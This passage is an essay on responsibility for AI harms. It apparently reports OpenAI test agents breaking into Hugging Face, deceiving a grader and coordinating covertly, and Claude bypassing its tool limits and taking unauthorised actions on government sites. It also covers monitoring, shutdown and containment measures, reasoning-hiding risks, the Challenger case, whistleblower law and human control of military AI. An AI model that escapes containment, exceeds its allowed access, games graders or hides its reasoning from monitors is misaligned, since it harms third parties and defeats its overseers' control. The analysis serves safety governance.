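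| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the connection |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI was still writing to Hugging Face as a worried customer. By then, more than two months had passed since OpenAI's own agents sent their first unauthorised messages, and about seven weeks since a team inside the company saw some of them.

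Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act was worse. By 27 June, responders had traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and to the improvised message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand how important the messages were. Some OpenAI employees had the information, but it evidently either did not reach or did not persuade the people who let the tests restart.

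After the break-in, OpenAI stopped all work on the experimental model, locked away its weights and paused some of its other training. It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and tests where its most capable models use tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and a warning does not guarantee that people will stop a test. On 27 June, they received an alert and let the test continue.

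OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, which could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but it means the company ran some of its most capable agents with much weaker protection than it gave the public product.

Some experts blame ordinary carelessness more than any new danger. Computer security researcher Franziska Roesner said in UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that companies seem to run complex connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, and that the results should not surprise security experts. Her colleague Noah Smith warned that outsiders know too little about "the cage the beast was in" to judge the wider risk. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar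 incidents as agents become more capable.

Roesner's explanation fits the weeks before the attack, when OpenAI ignored warnings that would have been alarming in any computer system. It explains less of the attack itself, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws that a conventional security review could also have missed. A company can reduce the risk of such attacks by repairing known flaws, but it also has to plan for agents that find new ones.

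### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic's report of 9 October covers smaller incidents that occurred while Claude was working on real websites during tests and internal use. The company had authorised it to carry out tasks there, with some limits. Anthropic describes four kinds of action that went too far: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassing the limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

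The false police tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and Anthropic's reviews had missed incidents before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the company's first search for hacking incidents overlooked one from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

Anthropic turned off live web access in its tests and told the affected agencies and the White House about the incidents. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) asks whether the new blocker Anthropic has built will hold. The incidents led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

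Anthropic calls the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in its earlier hacking incidents. This assessment seems fair for the cases it has published, and it deserves credit for publishing them. However, it withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement.

Both companies had monitored ordinary use more closely than tests. OpenAI read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in ExploitGym. Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring work had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The companies treated tests as a way to find dangers before release and overlooked that testing a dangerous ability could also cause harm.

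### Agents that check less in groups

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why a team of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. People, too, are often less likely to report a problem when others who might report it are present.

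Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Making safety a definite part of an agent's job did help, either by naming one agent as the safety lead or by having a coordinating agent publish a specification of what safe work required.

The tasks were much more ordinary than an attack on another company, so the remedy might not have stopped the agents at OpenAI. Those agents had a coordinator that handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but its assignments were mostly about deceiving the grader. Developers who use a lead agent therefore need to check what it is doing as well as whether the other agents follow it.

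### What effective management needs

A limit on an AI system provides little assurance until someone has tried to break it. After its July incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to first let the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. Testers should also check that the task is possible, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. Prompts should forbid internet use instead of telling the model that it has no connection, which is what Claude was falsely told in July.

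Detection has to cover training and tests as well as products, and someone has to check that the detectors work. Monitoring a model's reasoning is effective only if the model writes down what it is really doing. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company has since changed its training software to make this less likely.

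Developers also need to be able to stop an agent quickly. Early on the morning of 11 July, the agents found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on its servers. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30. An hour would have been fast enough that day, but it may be too slow for more capable agents, so OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown. Anthropic's new classifier acts sooner, because it blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Developers must also keep track of which models are running. After OpenAI shut down the experimental model and its relatives in July, it needed six more days to find and stop one remaining version.

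Someone must have the authority to stop a run, and that responsibility must be clear before an incident occurs. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had enough evidence to stop the test and advised against it. On 7 July, the company restarted its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. Its new rules are meant to specify who can pause a run, who must be told, and who can approve a restart. The rule on restarts matters as much as the rule on pauses, because researchers waiting for results will want to start again as soon as the immediate fault is fixed.

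Disclosure helps the people affected protect themselves, and it can also help the developer. Hugging Face's public announcement let OpenAI compare the incident with its own findings, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. Within weeks, OpenAI let in outside investigators and gave them unredacted records, which is more than most companies would do. But OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators reported that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

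Their agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned fixes would work. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

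## Who is responsible when thousands build one system

No one at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. Some people built training tasks that rewarded cheating, others reduced the safeguards for the test, on-call staff responded to an alert by advising that the test continue, and managers allowed a restart. Each can point to someone else whose decision mattered at least as much.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's policies that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel and five co-authors, defines the problem more narrowly, as arising only when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably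 hold any individual in it responsible. The book applies this definition separately to blame, accountability, liability and other senses of responsibility.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Four teams build an agent that tidies customers' databases, and each has a standard to meet:

- **Training.** The agent must ask permission before it deletes anything.
- **Interface.** Tasks must not stall, so the software approves any request that nobody answers within ten minutes.
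- **Monitoring.** An alarm must go off if the agent deletes something without approval.
- **Backup.** The system must keep copies of deleted data for 48 hours.

At seven on a Friday evening, the agent asks to delete a table of live orders. Everyone has gone home, so the software approves the request after ten minutes without a reply. No alarm goes off because the deletion was approved. The backup expires by Monday morning, and the customer loses the orders even though all four teams met their standards.

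TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, from an engineering course, describes a case in which a new material for firefighters' suits turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder. If nobody had reason to test the two together, a death from that cancer may be an accident. The lost orders are different, because anyone who had talked through one weekend with all four teams would have found the fault. If a manager had that job, she is to blame, but if nobody had it, someone should explain why the company left it undone.

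### The company as a responsible agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, because its judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's safety committee may release a model only if the tests, the monitoring and the means of shutting it down are all adequate. Its three members vote on each question:

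| | Tests adequate? | Monitoring adequate? | Shutdown adequate? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

A committee of three can approve the release of a model even though every member thinks the company should not release it, if the committee votes on each question separately and each gets two votes in favour. List and Pettit think an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls what it does. A large AI developer easily meets these conditions.

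Pettit (2007) had gone further, arguing that a group may be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick, and the committee shows why. Ada could have asked whether anyone in the room wanted to release the model, and would have learned that nobody did.

Whether a company is really a moral agent may not matter much in practice. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that, either way, a court can fine the company and its people bear the consequences. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because then everyone in it is equally guilty or equally excused. A fine for OpenAI would treat the employees who noticed the agents' messages in May the same as those who let the tests restart in July.

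The idea of group agency also applies much better to companies than to AI research as a whole. The field has no board, no way to vote on decisions and no money of its own, so nobody can answer for it and there is nothing to fine.

### A field that could have organised

Virginia Held discussed unorganised groups in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, three strangers come across a man trapped in a collapsed building. They can free him only by working together, but they have no leader and can't agree on how to do it, and he dies. Held thought we could still blame them for failing to become a group that could decide.

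Van de Poel and his co-authors make a similar point about people who share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent harm. AI researchers are much better placed to organise than three strangers in a street. They meet at the same conferences and review one another's papers, and the ACM code already obliges its members to see that missing standards get written.

AI researchers have also shown that they can act together. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in favour of slowing down the most advanced development. The letter weakens the excuse that researchers at competing companies cannot coordinate, although signing a letter is much easier than setting a standard that binds people who did not sign.

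Held's view leaves open how much each person owes. A doctoral student who never tried to organise the field deserves very little blame for its lack of standards. The people who run its conferences and laboratories deserve more, since a few of them could require safety evidence for certain kinds of work without waiting for the rest.

### What each person answers for

Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible far more often than people assume, because most of the usual excuses are weak.

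He points out, as Pitt did about the slave trade, that "someone else would have done it" would excuse everyone. He also proposes describing outcomes more precisely. An oil executive may not have caused a whole spill, but may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff are answerable for advising that the test could continue, but not for the entire break-in.

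A manager who rewards people for finishing fast cannot claim ignorance when some of them skip checks. Officials who say they had no choice usually had one but disliked both options.

The individual faults may still look tiny next to the harm. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint named people in advance to find and fix dangerous gaps in how the organisation works, so that it is clear who is accountable if they fail. In the database example, one such person would have been responsible for what happens at weekends. Thompson admits that the job requires independence as well as inside knowledge, which people usually get from colleagues they have grown close to.

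He also criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately blaming no individual. He thinks such a report gives future officials poor guidance. Aviation investigators, by contrast, keep blame out of their reports so that pilots will tell them the truth. AI companies need honest accounts at least as much, because they still know little about how their systems fail. Investigators can report which post-holder made each decision and leave any punishment to a separate process.

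Responsibility is harder to trace across organisations than within one. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) notes that loose networks with no clear hierarchy often develop automated cars and their software, so it is hard to say beforehand who is in command. An academic who publishes a cheaper way to train agents is part of a similar network, and she can't supervise the thousands of people who may use her method. Bridgman would have compared her to the miner who doesn't control what becomes of his iron.

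A researcher controls what she publishes. She may be the only person who knows where her method fails, so she should report the failures as prominently as the successes. If she foresees an obvious misuse, she can warn developers before publication or leave out the details that would most help someone misuse the method. Her duty is greater if the method has one main use. Someone who publishes a way to strip the safeguards from a public model has more to justify than someone who makes all training 5% faster.

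### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections, and rubber rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C). Engineers later found that gas had leaked past some of the rings. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

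The forecast for the 1986 Challenger launch was below freezing. On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. They knew that cold made the seals work less well, but not at what temperature a seal would fail. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

The engineers had better evidence than they used. In the discussion they compared only the flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later counted all 24 earlier flights for which it had data. Rings were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

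7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. This overstates the case a little, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but it would have been a serious warning.

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its rocket was ready to fly. That evening Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the engineers' data and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior vice-president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Lund later testified that they had found themselves having to prove that the boosters would not work.

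The reversal decided the matter because the evidence didn't prove whether the seals would hold or fail. NASA would have waited under its normal rule, but under the new one it flew. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice in June 2026, when they let the test run after an alert.

Several people could have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers only had to stand by their first recommendation, since a senior NASA engineer on the call had said he would not launch against it. Mulloy could have accepted it. The officials who gave final approval could have refused, but nobody told them about the dispute. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. He and the other engineers had no power to stop the launch. They might have tried to reach the top officials that night, but only by bypassing both their employer and their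 client.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers were following NASA's rules. Over several years they had come to accept damaged rings as normal, because every flight with damaged rings had landed safely. Her account explains well how they could miss the danger, and it brings the case closer to a true problem of many hands. But it doesn't excuse the four managers who overruled their own engineers that night, though the evidence had not changed.

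### From objecting to resigning

The easiest thing a worried researcher can do is object. An objection carries more weight when the researcher puts it in writing, describes a specific danger, makes a specific request, and sends it to someone who can act on it. Boisjoly's memo did not prevent the accident, but because of it his managers could not say later that no one had warned them.

Refusing a task is riskier, and it works best when the company needs the consent of the person refusing. McDonald's refusal to sign stopped mattering once someone else signed. After he told the commission about the engineers' objections, Thiokol demoted him. The company reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress, and he later led the redesign of the boosters.

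If a direct manager will not listen, the researcher can report to a safety committee, a board member or an anonymous channel inside the company. Reporting to a regulator or a journalist is riskier, though the ACM code accepts that it may be necessary. Going to a regulator first makes sense if one has the power and time to act, because a regulator can ask for documents and keep dangerous details secret better than a newspaper can.

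Resigning usually requires the greatest sacrifice. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He answered the accusations, agreed not to tell his colleagues his reasons, and went back to Britain. Historians generally describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

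Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and his silence kept it from influencing anyone who stayed. His later work mattered more. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. In a 1985 essay he recalled that other scientists had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. Their original reason for building it had gone, but hardly anyone reconsidered. An AI researcher who took a job because a more reckless rival might get there first should check from time to time whether that risk remains.

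### Protection for people who speak up

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the dangers they feared were mostly still legal.

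Legislators have since met part of that complaint:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Breaches of the act, and dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
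| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees, and contractors in one version | Any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, legal or not |

SB 53 also makes the largest developers set up an anonymous reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the law protects. An ordinary engineer who notices a danger may not be covered.

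The EU directive covers only breaches of law, but ignoring a serious risk from one of the most powerful models can itself breach the AI Act. The directive also shifts the burden of proof to the employer, so a company that punishes an employee after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

The American bill would do the most to address the 2024 letter. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It was still a proposal in late August. Sayidali and colleagues point to the Hugging Face attack as an example of why it is needed, because it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government.

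The disputes of the past year show how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In June the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

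In early October OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack, and says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and could not get removed. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The company defended its decision again in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

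Outsiders can't tell who is right, since a company may have good reasons to punish leaks and may also use leaks as a pretext. The effect on the remaining staff is the same either way. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that no one knows what is allowed if normal conduct can suddenly become a reason for dismissal. Written rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators would help honest employees and make it easier for the company to defend a justified dismissal.

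### Does dissent work?

Critics of resignation say that it removes careful people and leaves the decisions to less careful ones. The strength of this objection depends on the job. When someone who checks models for dangers leaves, the company may lose its only warning, while the departure of someone who makes models more capable slows the work a little. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had trained models, so the objection applies less to him than it would to one of the company's safety testers.

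People who stay can also lose their influence. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts, listened politely and carried on. Hirschman argued that complaints work better when the person complaining might leave. By that reasoning, a safety researcher gives up some of her influence if she decides never to resign, and uses it all up if she resigns over the first disagreement.

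Kokotajlo's case is the best evidence that dissent can change a decision at an AI company. OpenAI gave up a policy that had silenced its former employees, but it took a lot of publicity and one person's willingness to lose a fortune. Collective threats can work faster. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They were not protesting about safety, but employees clearly have power when nearly all of them agree.

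It is harder to say whether dissent has made a company slow down or test more. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. By then over a thousand people had signed the July letter, including 394 at OpenAI according to Korbak and colleagues, and Coxon's resignation had drawn lawmakers' attention. But the break-in had also put the company under great pressure, and Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. Dissent probably contributed, but nothing published so far shows how much.

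Internal dissent has also failed. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. It went through official channels, and President Truman probably never saw it. The signers stayed and Rotblat left, and neither choice affected the outcome. A researcher should therefore ask who will read an objection and what that person can stop.

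### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so fewer people work on each change. A change to a monitoring program that might once have involved six engineers now involves one, who describes what she wants and approves the result. This makes it easier to identify who is responsible. The engineer is, because she chose to use the model's code, and blaming the model would repeat the old habit of blaming the computer.

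She can't read everything, though. If agents propose 200 changes in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she could only pretend to meet a duty to check every line. She and her managers can instead decide which changes need a person's full attention. A new button colour doesn't need it, but code that grants permissions, assigns rewards in training, keeps logs or shuts an agent down does, because a mistake there can hide or cause many others.

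Laboratories can also use AI to review code written by AI, but a copy of the model that wrote the code may miss nearly every flaw in it. Suppose a laboratory makes 5,000 changes a day and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw. An independent reviewer that misses one flaw in ten would let one through every two days, while a copy might let through almost five a day. A manager who knows this and relies on the copy anyway cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk.

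When fewer people are involved, there are also fewer chances for someone to object. If six engineers work on a change, any of them may refuse, and the company has to persuade or replace that person. Now, if an engineer refuses, an agent may finish the task within hours. Individual refusal therefore loses some of its force, and researchers who want to influence a company will depend more on acting together and on legal protection.

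AI agents sometimes object too. A few did during the Hugging Face attack, when no one at OpenAI was reading what they wrote. A laboratory that gives its engineers' work to agents should send the agents' objections to someone with the authority to stop the work.

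## What human control of AI in weapons requires

Software can propose targets faster than people can check them, so armies that use AI face the same problem as an engineer with 200 code changes to approve in a day. Unlike a bad code change, a mistaken approval may kill someone and can't be undone. Most governments agree that people must stay in control of the use of force, but they disagree about what that control requires. The requirements depend partly on what the AI is doing.

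### Three military uses

An AI system can analyse information for a commander, for example by translating intercepted messages or summarising reports about an enemy's fuel supplies. It can recommend targets by identifying buildings, vehicles or people and ranking them for attack. It can also be part of an autonomous weapon, which selects a target and attacks it without further human action.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. According to a 2023 interview with the manufacturer's chief executive, a human operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the operator's superiors stopped requiring this, the same drone could be an autonomous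 weapon.

Autonomous weapons are older than language models. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar stations on its own since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can choose and attack targets without radio contact. Some analysts think Libyan government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 this way a few years earlier, but its manufacturer disputes this. None of these weapons is known to run on a frontier model.

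Frontier models are known to help with analysis. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), cites reports from March that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude in its war with Iran. She writes that armies already use AI to generate targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The public record doesn't show how much of that work frontier models do. No frontier model is known to select and attack targets by itself. Anthropic refused to allow that use. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon reportedly prohibits it too and keeps the company's models in the cloud, where they could not steer a drone that had lost its radio link.

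Even AI used only for analysis can lead to a wrongful attack. Suppose a model summarises ten reports about a warehouse and leaves out the one that mentions families sheltering inside. A commander who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about them.

### The American standard

The main American rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense has never defined "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship has seconds to fire and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a city may have more time and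 thousands of civilians below it.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A new autonomous weapon normally has to go through these steps:

1. **Approval before development.** Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. The weapon must be able to keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
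2. **Testing.** The department tests the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
3. **Approval before use.** The vice chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different from the first time, check the test results, the training and a full legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
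4. **Monitoring.** The military watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings and tests again when they matter. A substantially different version needs new approval.

The directive also requires designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, as far as is "appropriate". No American or European law on frontier AI requires that much understanding. Read strictly, the directive would keep today's frontier models out of weapons, since no one can fully explain them. But a reviewer could accept an explanation of what the system does and when it fails, which is closer to what a commander needs.

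The exceptions are broad. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need the senior approvals, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

The senior review does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system. This is sensible, because a wrong recommendation can kill the same people as a wrong choice by a drone. Reviewers would then have to ask how many recommendations each officer gets, as well as how accurate the software is.

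The present rule's wording can also be unclear when a weapon is supposed to attack only selected targets. An operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, the software is deciding which tanks belonged to the formation, a judgment the operator was supposed to make.

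On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This does not require anyone to act before the weapon fires. The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for meeting their legal obligations. No revised directive is known to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

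The department can change its own directive without asking Congress. In June a Senate committee approved rules that stress human judgment and responsibility. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In September the defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations.

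### Meaningful human control

Many other governments and most campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which requires people to make the important decisions about force, with enough knowledge, time and authority to answer for them. According to The Cove, a website for Australian soldiers, 42 states called for it in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain also uses the phrase but interprets it as human involvement suited to the context, which is close to the American position. "Meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" unless someone explains what makes control meaningful.

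In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential explanation of such control. They set two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy tanks, and the crew of one tank climbs out and surrenders. The commander now has a decisive reason not to attack that tank. A drone that recognises only the shape of a tank will attack anyway, so it is not under meaningful human control at that moment, even if a person pressed the launch button. A system could meet the condition with nobody watching it, as long as it changed its behaviour whenever the relevant reasons required.

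No machine can recognise everything that might count as a reason to hold fire, but commanders can reduce what a weapon has to recognise by limiting where it operates. A naval gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea doesn't have to recognise a surrendering crew. The same gun in a harbour full of fishing boats and small aircraft would have to make much finer distinctions.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if an engineer understands the model and a commander understands the battlefield, but neither knows how the model behaves there.

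Besides making the system accurate, designers therefore have to measure how often it goes wrong in conditions such as at night, in rain or among people who carry farm tools that look like rifles, and give those figures to its users. The display should show the evidence behind a recommendation and how old that evidence is. A confidence score of 92% means little if no one knows whether the system is right in 92% of the cases it scores that way. Designers should also test whether officers understand the system well enough to predict its mistakes, and keep records of who saw what before each attack. If no officer can learn to predict the serious mistakes, the condition for human control is not met and nobody should field the system for that use.

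These duties apply less directly to someone who builds a general-purpose model, since she may never learn which targets it helps to choose. But the military contractor who adapts the model cannot supply error figures for it if it changes without notice. The developer can at least announce changes, keep old versions available for testing and describe known failures.

### Twenty seconds for each target

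A person needs enough time to think to meet either condition. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,440 in eight hours. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, 144 of those targets are mistakes, and she has to find them among 1,296 correct ones.

| Time per target | Targets one reviewer can check in eight hours | Reviewers needed for 1,440 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |
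| 2 minutes | 240 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 180 |

An army that assigns one person to review 1,440 AI recommendations a day gives her at most a minute for each, even if she works all 24 hours. Her commanders share the blame for mistakes she had no time to find.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said that early in the war officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

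The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it complied with international law and Israeli rules. No outside investigator is known to have seen the records that could settle the dispute.

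If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have fixed the reviews. Checking that the target is a man reveals a mistake only when the system has marked a woman, so it misses the error that matters most, which is marking a man who is not a militant.

### How people treat machine advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although they had been told that the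 instruments contradicting it were fully reliable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to a military one. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and decided which it was. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, they reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance.

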